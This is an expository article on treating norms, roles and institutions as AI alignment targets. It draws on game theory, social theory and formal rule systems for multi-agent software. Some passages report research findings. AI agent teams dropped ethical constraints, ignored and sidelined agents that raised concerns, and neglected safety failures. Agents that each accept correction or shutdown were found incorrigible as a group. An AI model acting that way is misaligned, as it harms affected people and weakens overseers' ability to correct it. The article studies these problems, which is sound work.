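# Specifying social structures and institutions as targets for AI alignment

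## What it means to align a group of agents

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave in accordance with human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure they really want the purpose they put into a machine. A system's alignment target is the standard it should conform to. Developers have mostly used either people's preferences or written principles as targets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers the raters prefer. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes down principles and uses them to generate the feedback for training.

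Both methods concern one system and the people it serves. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) notes that standard techniques such as RLHF typically align individual models before deployment. Even for individual models, researchers often leave the target vague. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) sorted 281 papers on language technology by the target each pursued, and the most common label was "underspecified".

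A different proposal takes norms, roles and institutions as the target of alignment. Its supporters want to specify what a purchasing agent owes a selling agent, who may settle a dispute between them, and what happens when one of them breaks the rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes AI agents that lack such structures. They gather information, post content and negotiate deals across the open internet, each for its own user, with no shared protocol and no way to resolve disputes. The paper argues that such agents do not form a society, however often they interact.

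### Norms, conventions and institutions

In this literature, an agent is a person or an AI system that chooses actions. Road traffic illustrates most of the other terms. Driving on one side of the road is a convention, a regularity that each member of a group follows because the others do. Letting cars merge in turn is a norm, a standard of behaviour that members hold one another to. A driver who refuses to let anyone in may face a sanction, a penalty that others impose for breaking a norm or rule, which can range from a honk to a fine. A traffic officer has a role, a position with its own duties, permissions and powers, such as permission to stop other people's cars. The highway code, the licensing office, the police and the courts together form an institution, a lasting system of rules, roles and enforcement that structures interaction. Theorists of social order disagree on whether an institution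 consists of the rules themselves or the behaviour they sustain.

Norms differ from values, the more familiar object of alignment research. Dönmez and Falenska, drawing on sociology and psychology, describe values as abstract goals, such as equality, that carry over from one situation to another. Norms are local: they are expectations about conduct in a particular role and setting, such as disclosing one's sources. This also makes them easier to test for, since an observer can check whether an agent disclosed its sources but can hardly check in the same way whether it honoured equality.

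The definition of an institution needs little change to apply to software. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an institution for AI agents as a system that tells them which rules apply, keeps track of who may do what, and can also block actions, shape incentives and settle what happens after an intervention. The preprint takes its underlying idea, that rules and enforcement cause behaviour, from the economists Douglass North and Elinor Ostrom and from earlier research on multi-agent software by Boella and colleagues.

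In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Both work, and a driver who knows which side others use hardly needs the threat of a fine to do the same. Some equilibria, however, are bad for everyone in them.

### Four faithful agents and a common pool

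Suppose that four AI agents each act for a different principal, the person or organisation whose interests the agent serves. Each agent holds 10 units and decides whether to put them into a common pool. The pool multiplies whatever it receives by 1.6 and pays the result out in four equal shares, to those that contributed and those that did not. This is a small version of the public goods game, which, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) explains, economists and political scientists use to study the tension between individual and collective interest. If agent *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, and *C* is the sum of all four contributions, its principal receives

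payoff of *i* = 10 − *c*ᵢ + 0.4 × *C*

since each share is a quarter of 1.6 times the pool. If all four contribute, the pool grows from 40 to 64 and each principal gets 16. If none does, each keeps 10. If three contribute and one withholds, the pool pays 12 to everyone, and the free-rider's principal has 22 in total.

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff if this agent contributes | Payoff if it withholds |
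|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 |

In every row, contributing 10 leaves an agent 6 worse off than withholding, because each unit in the pool is worth 1.6 to the group but returns only 0.4 to its contributor. An agent that serves its own principal faithfully will therefore withhold, even if it can predict the other three perfectly. All four withhold, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and each principal ends with 10 instead of the 16 it would have if all four contributed. The same problem arises for any multiplier larger than 1 and smaller than the number of agents.

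None of the agents has malfunctioned, and making them more faithful would not help. If proper alignment meant caring about all four principals, and each agent maximised the total, all four would contribute and reach 16 apiece. But one such agent among three free-riders leaves its own principal with 4, and a principal who foresaw this might well choose a different agent. This kind of alignment also changes the target from one principal's interests to everyone's, and somebody has to decide on that change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that when a single agent has several principals (its developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user), whose interests take precedence is partly a governance choice that technique alone does not settle.

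A better reply is that the agents could promise to contribute on condition that the others do. That would work if each could rely on the promise, which requires someone to record it and respond to a breach. For instance, a fine of more than 6 for withholding would make contributing the better choice in every row. Either way, the solution is an arrangement among the agents that none of them can supply alone. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* predicts that such cases will be common, because AI agents increasingly share tools, finite resources and decision authority. It calls these shared resources "artificial commons" and recommends that evaluators test a model inside the institution where it will work.

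### Teams that share a goal

The pool game depends on a conflict of interest between principals, but groups of AI agents can also do worse than their members without one. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten of the tasks were to produce consulting proposals and were modelled on cases in which US regulators had acted against a company. The other two were to produce software. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The agents in each team had separate roles and a common goal.

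With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of that gap came from single agents refusing the job, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, with averages of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

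The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split the task into parts, and any constraint it did not write into a part tended to disappear. For example, an agent that was asked for financial projections produced them without considering whom the plan would hurt. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored these agents and then left them out of later messages.

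The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly closed on the consulting tasks and one of the software tasks but stayed at full size on the other software task. Shen and colleagues did not find it in two OpenAI models, though one scored low on ethics with or without a team and the other struggled to follow the team's procedures. More capable models do not reliably remove the gap. A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data supplied. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, worked as a team of one manager and eight coders, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points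 lower than when it worked alone. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, an effect known from studies of bystanders. Agents kept to their own modules and did not fix failures that they would have addressed if they had been responsible for the whole job. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. These measures add a role and a written rule to the group without changing the model.

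A group can also lack other properties that each of its members has. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each be corrigible, meaning ready to accept correction or shutdown, but incorrigible as a group. Großmann describes a study of opinion dynamics by De Marzo and colleagues in which pressure to conform drove a population of agents to the opposite of the position each held by default.

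Großmann, who relies on several of these studies, concedes that they use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A sceptic can therefore say that the teams exposed flaws the individual models already had. The experiments support the weaker claim that a model's good conduct on its own is poor evidence of good conduct in a team. The pool game supports the stronger claim that flawless agents can produce a bad result, but only because it assumes that each agent is aligned to a separate principal.

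### What a proposal may specify

Someone who wants the four agents to reach 16 could specify the rules of their environment, including what each agent may do, what it can see of the others, and the penalty for a breach. The fine for withholding is one such rule. They could also leave the game unchanged and specify the agents' dispositions, for example by training them to contribute as long as the others do. Or they could specify the process for making and revising the rules, such as a vote among the four principals on how large the fine should be and when to change it.

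These are easy to confuse because a fine on selfish agents and a cooperative disposition without a fine can yield the same 16 each, but they fail in different ways. The fine stops working when nobody can detect who withheld. Agents disposed to contribute as long as others do will stop once a stubborn free-rider joins, and training the original four more carefully will not keep that newcomer out. A process can repair either failure, but only if the people running it notice the problem and have the authority to act.

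Proposals differ in what they emphasize. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of simulated markets, treats agents as black boxes that adapt to payoffs and access rights, and advises designers not to rely on the agents' internal norm-following. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) stresses process, arguing that institutions will need continual adaptation and that legitimate human authority must decide on collective objectives and acceptable risks. Großmann discusses Gabriel and Keeling's view that, because people's values differ, AI should be aligned to principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process.

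### Five positions and three disputes

The main proposals fall into five positions. The oldest in computer science is to write institutions as formal rules that software can check. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) summarises Crawford and Ostrom's grammar for such rules, in which each rule specifies whom it governs, what it requires, permits or forbids, under which conditions, and what follows from a breach. Supporters of changing incentives use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested choices lead to a chosen outcome. Those who favour learned norms want agents with normative competence, the ability to find out which norms hold in a community and act on them. Contractualists hold that rules need justified agreement, meaning that the people concerned could accept them or could not reasonably reject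 them. Advocates of joint reform argue that AI systems and human institutions have to change together, so a court or market that uses AI is itself a target for alignment.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, has separate entries for work close to the last two positions. Its *Multi-agent first* page lists eight papers on the social contract and 13 on what should be aligned besides single agents. Some authors go further and design whole societies of agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons and proposes a full set of institutions, including one for citizenship and enforcement, one for certifying skills, and one that protects core values and allows them to be revised.

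These authors disagree on three questions. One is whether institutions made for people work on AI agents at all. A fine or a bad reputation deters someone who remembers it and cares about it. But *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain, assumes that many agents keep no memory between sessions and lose little from disapproval. Sanctions must therefore also physically limit what an offender can do.

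Another question is whether people can design order among agents or it arises unplanned. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of large language model agents developed shared conventions and collective biases through decentralised interaction.

The remaining dispute is whether the target should be the norms people now have or better ones, and who decides which are better. Großmann observes that views on gender and sexuality that were widespread some decades ago may no longer be acceptable, so a system tied to the norms of its day could end up upholding views its users have since abandoned. AI systems may also help to change the norms by which people later judge them, so existing norms may not be a fixed target either.

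## How earlier theories explain social order

Nothing stopped the four agents in the pool game from withholding, and they all lost as a result. People facing the same choice often do better. They wait their turn, keep promises to strangers and look after shared pastures, even when they could gain by cheating. Sociologists call the question of how people manage this the problem of order, and most proposals for governing AI agents use one of the older answers to it.

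### Fear and upbringing

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that without a common power over them, people live in a state of war with everyone else. Nobody farms, builds or ships goods across the sea, because nobody can be sure of keeping the proceeds. People could promise one another peace, but each would have reason to break the promise before the others did. Hobbes proposed a sovereign, a visible power that holds people to their agreements through fear of punishment, much as the fine for withholding deters people from breaking their agreement in the pool game.

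Fear keeps order only if someone watches people and punishes those who disobey. A ruler cannot personally frighten a whole population, so the officers who carry out the punishments need some other reason to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that Hobbes had the order of explanation wrong. Hobbes derives government from a contract, but a contract depends on the practice of promising, which people without any social order would not yet have.

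The American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave a different answer in *The Structure of Social Action* (1937). He argued that people who only pursue their own ends will turn to force and fraud whenever these work, and that fear alone cannot hold them together for long. Order lasts because the members of a society share values. Children learn these values through their upbringing and come to want to do what others expect of them. On this account, the four agents would contribute without a fine because withholding would seem wrong to them.

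In the 1950s Parsons added that every society must perform four functions. It has to draw resources from its surroundings (adaptation), mainly through the economy. It has to set and pursue common goals (goal attainment), through politics. It has to hold its parts together and settle their conflicts (integration), for instance through courts. And it has to pass on its values and keep people committed to them (latency, or pattern maintenance), largely through families and schools. The scheme is a useful checklist but a weaker explanation, since a society may need courts and still fail to get them.

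Another sociologist, Dennis Wrong (1961), thought that Parsons had portrayed people as too obedient. As Wrong summarised the prevailing theory, people internalise norms and also try to meet others' expectations in order to think well of themselves. But such people would hardly ever be tempted to break a rule, so Hobbes's question would not arise. Wrong preferred Freud's view that people are social but never fully socialised, because upbringing restrains their impulses without removing them.

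If Wrong's argument holds, a society that relies on upbringing still needs some way to deal with members whose upbringing failed or only partly worked. Shen and colleagues' experiments with teams suggest that AI developers who train good conduct into a model likewise need some way to deal with models in which that training failed or only partly worked.

### Conventions and social norms

Some kinds of order need neither punishment nor shared values. Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat, who keep in stroke without any promise because neither gets anywhere otherwise. The American philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into an exact definition in *Convention* (1969). Take a regularity R in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation. R is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

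1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow R;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants all to follow R, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is an alternative, incompatible with R, that everyone would want all to follow if at least all but one did.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone".

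Driving on the left satisfies every clause. Each driver keeps left, expects the others to do so, and wants every one of them to, because even one driver on the right endangers everybody. Keeping right would have worked just as well. Universal withholding in the pool game is a Nash equilibrium, but it fails clause 4 because an agent that withholds would prefer that one of the others contribute.

Queueing is harder to fit to Lewis's definition. Suppose that five people are waiting at a counter and each needs two minutes. If the fifth pushes to the front, she waits no time instead of eight minutes, and each of the other four waits two minutes longer. She would therefore prefer that everyone except her queue, and anyone else not already at the front has the same reason to want an exception for themselves. This violates clause 4. Clause 3 also fails, because each of them likes best the combination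 in which they alone push in. Everyone gains from avoiding a scramble, but Lewis's definition does not cover the queue until something makes pushing in unattractive.

Lewis expected conventions to acquire some force of this kind. He argued that people who see someone break a convention see him acting against their preferences and his own, and they tend to reproach or distrust him. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough. She thinks conventions are by nature about what people should do, but a group of rational agents could in theory keep a Lewis convention without ever treating it as a norm. Her counterexample is that sending a thank-you note after a dinner party may remain the convention in a social circle where few people still do it.

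The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives a separate definition for cases like the queue. Bicchieri keeps the term "social norm" for rules that apply where people's interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. Such a rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and when it applies, and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

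- **Empirical expectations:** they believe that enough other people follow the rule.
- **Normative expectations:** they believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others may punish or reward them.

The queue meets this definition. A customer knows that the rule applies at a counter but not in a rush for the lifeboats. She waits because the others are waiting and would think badly of her if she did not. If everyone were jostling, she would jostle too. Driving on the left is only a convention by Bicchieri's standard, since a driver who expects others to keep left needs no further reason to do so. But Bicchieri adds that people blame a reckless driver for endangering others, and that conventions tend to become social norms when breaking them harms other people. The same rule can be a convention for some people and a social norm for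 others, depending on why they follow it.

Bicchieri also shows how a norm changes the game people are playing. Take two players who get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A selfish player always defects. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and likes being cheated least. For her there are now two equilibria, a good one and a bad one, and her choice depends on whom she thinks she is facing. Suppose, for illustration, that her dislike of cheating lowers the value of a lone defection from 4 to 0.5. If *q* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3*q* to her and defecting is worth 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*). She cooperates when

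3*q* > 1 − 0.5*q*, or *q* > 2/7.

Cooperation can therefore collapse because people lose confidence in one another, even if nobody's character has changed. Bicchieri points to experiments with repeated games of this kind, in which cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

A norm can therefore also exist without anyone being seen to follow it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving people who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. Someone who recorded only their behaviour would have found little sign of the norm of reciprocity that explained it.

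### Rules, equilibria and statuses

Douglass North gave the best-known statement of the view that institutions are rules. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), he called them the rules of the game in a society, the constraints people devise to shape their dealings with one another. This view suits reformers because a legislature can write rules, but people ignore many written rules. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) discusses American highways where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but many people drive at up to 75. The police tolerate small excesses and fine larger ones, so drivers have little reason to slow down to 65 and the police have little reason to chase them.

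Theorists such as the political scientist Randall Calvert and the economic historian Avner Greif therefore define an institution as an equilibrium of behaviour, so on the highway the police are as much a part of it as the drivers. Greif's best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who sent goods abroad with agents they could not watch. Greif reads their letters as showing that the merchants shared news about agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. Honesty was profitable for an agent because it could bring him years of work. A known cheat had no such future to lose, so a merchant had no reason to hire him. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this reading and argue that the traders also relied on courts.

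The difference between the two views matters when an institution is the target for alignment, because a designer can specify a limit of 65 but the agents may settle at 75, and testing the written rule will not reveal this.

The philosopher John Searle argues in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that both views leave out what makes something an institution. Many rules regulate things people could do anyway, such as driving, but constitutive rules create new social facts. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, squirrel pelts counted as money in medieval Finland, though nothing about a pelt itself makes it money. In *What Is an Institution?* (2007), Searle adds that people usually give something such a status to create powers, including rights and duties. Roles work this way too, so a traffic officer has her powers because people accept that someone with her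 appointment counts as an officer. Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that, for Searle, this acceptance is collective and does not reduce to what each individual accepts.

Searle thought that some physical thing must always carry the status, even if it is only a blip on a computer disk. In an exchange with Searle about *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher Barry Smith objected that a blip records money but is not money itself. Institutions for software agents would consist largely of such records, for example a register of suspended agents.

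Hindriks and Guala try to unite all three views using a model of a simple form of property. Two farmers each decide whether to use a piece of land, with the payoffs below (farmer A's first).

| | B uses the land | B stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the land** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A stays off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the land, they fight and get nothing. It is better for one to use it and the other to stay off, but each would rather be the user, and the payoffs in the table favour neither. They can solve this by letting whoever arrives first use the land. If each is equally likely to be first, each gets 1.5 on average, and neither gains by ignoring who came first. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because the players tie their choices to a shared signal, here the order of arrival, as drivers do at a traffic light.

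Some butterflies do the same. A male speckled wood that already holds a patch of sunlight nearly always drives off an intruder. Hindriks and Guala do not count this as an institution, because butterflies are stuck with one pattern, whereas people can state a rule and replace it with another. They conclude that institutions are "rules in equilibrium", meaning that people can state the rule and nobody gains by breaking it while the others follow it.

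They then argue that constitutive rules are ordinary rules with a new word added. The rule "Whoever occupies land first has the right to its exclusive use" can be split into two rules, that land is the property of its first occupant and that people have the right to exclusive use of their property. The word "property" is a convenient shorthand, but people would behave the same way without it.

A defender of Searle can answer that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The farmers' strategies only specify when to use the land and when to stay off. An owner with a right may leave her field idle, and a trespasser wrongs her even if no fight follows. Hindriks and Guala's rule includes that right, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs. The objection seems sound insofar as they claim to have explained rights, but it is weaker against their model of why people respect a boundary.

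Hodgson (2015) argues in *On defining institutions* that defining institutions is a separate task from analysing them, and that behaviour is usually a poor basis for a definition. In practice, a designer can leave the definition open. An institution for AI agents needs both a text that specifies who holds which status and agents with reason to act accordingly.

### Made and grown order

People can follow rules that nobody invented. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished made order, such as an army or a firm, from grown order, such as a language or a market. Someone arranges a made order for a purpose, and it can be no more complex than its makers can oversee. A grown order forms when many people follow rules while pursuing their own plans. It has no purpose of its own, but it can draw on knowledge scattered among those people, such as what each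 trader knows about local supplies. Hayek concluded that a government can improve the general rules of a grown order but will usually do damage if it commands particular results.

Although Hayek argued against design, he accepted that people might deliberately write every rule and still get a grown order, because nobody planned the pattern that results. For example, the owner of a platform for AI agents could write all of its rules without anyone choosing the prices that emerge on it.

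Many theorists think social norms develop without anyone designing them. *Social Norms*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares them to a grammar, which also tells people what is acceptable and has no designer. But being unplanned and stable does not make a norm good, and such norms can be terrible. Bicchieri describes how footbinding in China spread from a small group until it became a condition for marriage. A family that spared its daughters would have made them unmarriageable, so each family had reason to continue a practice that crippled its own children.

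### Ostrom's commons

Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had to govern something valuable together, such as a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal. Many economists expected the users to ruin it unless a government took control or somebody divided it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom showed that some communities had avoided both for centuries. She compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed, and found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

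1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules on use and upkeep suit local conditions.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence and the number of repeats.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
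8. In larger systems, the users organise all this in nested layers.

One of her cases, taken from the anthropologist Robert Netting, is the Swiss village of Törbel. Its farmers owned their own fields but shared the summer pastures higher up the mountain. Under a rule from 1517, no one could send more cows there than he could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it tied each family's share of the grass to the hay it could produce below. An official fined anyone who sent too many cows and kept half of the fine.

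That half deals with a problem Hobbes left open, which is that monitoring is itself a public good. Everyone in the village gains when somebody catches a cheat, but each would rather leave the trouble to a neighbour. Törbel gave one person an incentive to do it.

Ostrom also separated three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as how many cows a farmer may send up to the pasture. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change operational rules, which the cattle owners in Törbel did at a yearly meeting. Constitutional rules determine who takes part in those decisions and how collective-choice rules are made. The village statutes set some of these rules by reserving pasture rights for citizens, so an outsider who bought land in Törbel did not gain a share. In the pool game, the fine for withholding is an operational rule. A vote among the four principals on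 the size of the fine belongs to the collective-choice level, and whether a fifth principal may vote is a constitutional question.

Ostrom did not claim that her principles were necessary for success, and she warned against using them as a blueprint. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found broad support for the principles, though they proposed splitting each of three principles in two. But most of the evidence comes from people who expected to live beside one another for the rest of their lives, so a small fine or a bad reputation mattered more to them than it would among strangers.

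### What AI proposals take from these theories

Proposals for AI agents tend to combine several of these sources. The table lists their main sources, or the closest earlier theory where the influence is less direct.

| Proposal for AI agents | Source | What it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules that software can check | Searle; Ostrom, through the grammar of rules she wrote with Sue Crawford | Statuses of the form "X counts as Y"; a standard pattern for stating rules |
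| Changed incentives | Hobbes; North | Penalties and enforcement that make compliance pay |
| Learned norms | Lewis; Bicchieri; Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's theory of law | Expectations about what others do and what they will punish |
| Rules justified by agreement | The social contract tradition since Hobbes | Consent as the source of a rule's authority |
| Joint reform of AI and human institutions | Ostrom | Rules that the people under them can revise |
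| Whole societies of agents | Parsons | A list of functions that the design must cover |

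## Institutions written as formal rules for software agents

The oldest of the five positions is that a designer can write down an institution exactly, in a form that software can check, without knowing how the agents that enter it think. An early version came from robotics, where a Stanford project in the early 1990s planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building and let members of the department program them individually. No programmer could foresee every encounter between the robots, and robots that negotiated each encounter might have had to negotiate at every step.

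*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes giving such robots something like traffic laws. A social law, in this sense, forbids certain actions in certain situations. Every programmer obeys it and can rely on the others to obey it too.

### Social laws

A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot would get anywhere. With no law, a robot could try any route but could not be sure that any of them was clear. Shoham and Tennenholtz define what lies between these extremes as follows:

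- A **constraint** is a pair (*a*, φ). It forbids action *a* in every state where the condition φ is true.
- A **social law** is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.
- **T(*s*, *a*, law)** is the set of states in which an agent may end up if it takes action *a* in state *s* while the law is in force. It can contain several states because the result also depends on what other agents do. A stricter law can shrink this set but never enlarge it.
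- **Focal states** are the states that agents may need to travel between, such as the loading bays in a warehouse.
- A law is **useful** if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of states. In their proof, an agent can move from one state to the next only if the law bans certain other actions, so choosing the bans means solving a logic puzzle already known to be hard.

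This difficulty matters less because the designer has to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work. The problem also becomes tractable when an agent's state divides into a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws apply to changes in any one component.

The simplest of their traffic laws suits robots that cannot see one another. Here it is on a four-by-four grid, where each arrow shows the only move the law allows from that square.

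| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 4** | ↓ | ← | ← | ← |
| **Row 3** | → | → | ↓ | ↑ |
| **Row 2** | ↓ | ← | ← | ↑ |
| **Row 1** | → | → | → | ↑ |

The arrows form a loop through all 16 squares. All the robots advance along it one square at a time, so they never collide, and each eventually reaches every square. The law is therefore useful even if every square is a focal state. It is also wasteful, because a robot in row 2, column 1 has just come from column 2, and returning there takes 15 steps instead of one. On a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, such a detour takes *n*² − 1 steps.

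Robots that can see the neighbouring squares can follow a better law. Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a coarser network of one-way streets over the grid and let whichever robot reaches a junction first go first. If the grid is large and the robots are few, a trip that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes about 3*n* steps, and each robot can plan its own errands. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) goes further by looking for the useful law with the fewest constraints, so that an agent whose abilities or goals change can adapt without getting in the others' way.

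Some goals require a law that keeps track of past events. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) describes a producer that can serve one customer at a time while two customers keep making requests. A law that considers only the current state can bar the producer from serving one customer, bar it from serving the other, or leave it free to choose. Under either ban, one customer is never served, and a producer that is free to choose may pick the same customer every time. A law that records whose turn it is ensures that the producer serves both. But finding laws of this kind is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it provably takes exponential time in the worst cases. The paper also gives a fast test of whether a new agent will eventually be able to tell which norms are in force, however it behaves.

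All of this assumes that agents obey the laws. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* describes a warehouse where every robot returns its tools to the storage area, until a new designer brings in a robot that pursues only its own performance. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* points out that an agent may do better by breaking a social law that everyone else obeys. In the pool game, for example, a law against withholding would give each principal 16, but an agent that could break it unnoticed would get 22. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to obey. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field, and tries to replace it by treating the choice of a law as an auction among self-interested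 agents.

### Obligations and powers

To describe a rule that agents can break, a formal language has to separate what an agent ought to do from what it does. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, provides such a language. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern form in 1951. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, logicians usually start from obligation and define the other notions from it. If O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, then

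- *p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*
- *p* is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*

where ¬ means "not". O*p* does not imply *p*. "Agent 2 must contribute" stays true while agent 2 withholds, and a monitor can detect the breach by comparing the two.

The standard system has trouble with what should happen after a breach. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle that carries over to the pool game. Let *c* mean that agent 2 contributes and *f* that it pays a fine:

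1. Agent 2 must contribute: O*c*.
2. It must be the case that if agent 2 contributes, it pays no fine: O(*c* → ¬*f*).
3. If agent 2 withholds, it must pay a fine: ¬*c* → O*f*.
4. Agent 2 withholds: ¬*c*.

Statements 1 and 2 imply that agent 2 must not pay a fine, while 3 and 4 imply that it must. An axiom of the standard system rules out conflicting obligations, so the four statements are inconsistent, although anyone who administers fines would accept them all. Logicians have responded by developing systems in which obligations depend on conditions or times. A programmer can treat the breach as an event that ends the duty to contribute and starts a duty to pay the fine.

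An institution also has to specify who has the power to change what. In 1996 the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave a formal account of such powers, using rules of Searle's form "X counts as Y in context C". At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid only if the person has registered and the lot is open. The pool game could have a registrar whose message "agent 2 is suspended" counts as a suspension, while the same message from any other agent would have no effect.

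Having a power is different from having permission to use it. Suppose the registrar must hold a hearing before it suspends anyone. If the hearing is only a duty, a suspension without one breaks a rule but still takes effect. To make such a suspension void, the designer has to include the hearing as a condition in the "counts as" rule.

### Blocking an action or punishing it

The pool's designer can enforce the duty to contribute by having the software deduct 10 units from every agent, which makes withholding impossible. Researchers call this regimentation. Alternatively, the software can let agents choose and penalise those that withhold. Huang and colleagues' model uses regimentation and lists the actions that are unavailable in each state. They suggest that a later version could instead attach a penalty to each action, so that agents could break a norm and take the penalty.

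Regimentation, in which software blocks forbidden actions, works even on an agent that forgets past fines or does not care about them. But it only covers actions that pass through the software. If two agents agree by private message to fix a price, an auction platform that checks only the form of each bid will accept their bids. Regimentation also rules out justified exceptions, such as a robot going the wrong way down a one-way lane to avoid hitting someone. A penalty leaves room for such exceptions, but somebody has to notice the breach and judge the excuse, and the agent must have something to lose.

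It therefore makes sense to block actions that are easy to define and always wrong, such as spending units an agent does not have, and to use penalties where exceptions may be legitimate.

### Electronic institutions and organisation models

Researchers in Barcelona built some of the most complete systems based on regimentation, which they called electronic institutions. One of their models was the fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes, where the price of a lot falls until a buyer stops it. Their design tool, ISLANDER (2002), lets a designer specify four things:

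- the roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, and the vocabulary they share;
- the scenes, such as registration, auction and payment, each with a protocol that fixes who may send which message at which point;
- the routes by which agents in each role may move between scenes;
- the obligations that one scene creates for another, such as the duty to pay after a winning bid.

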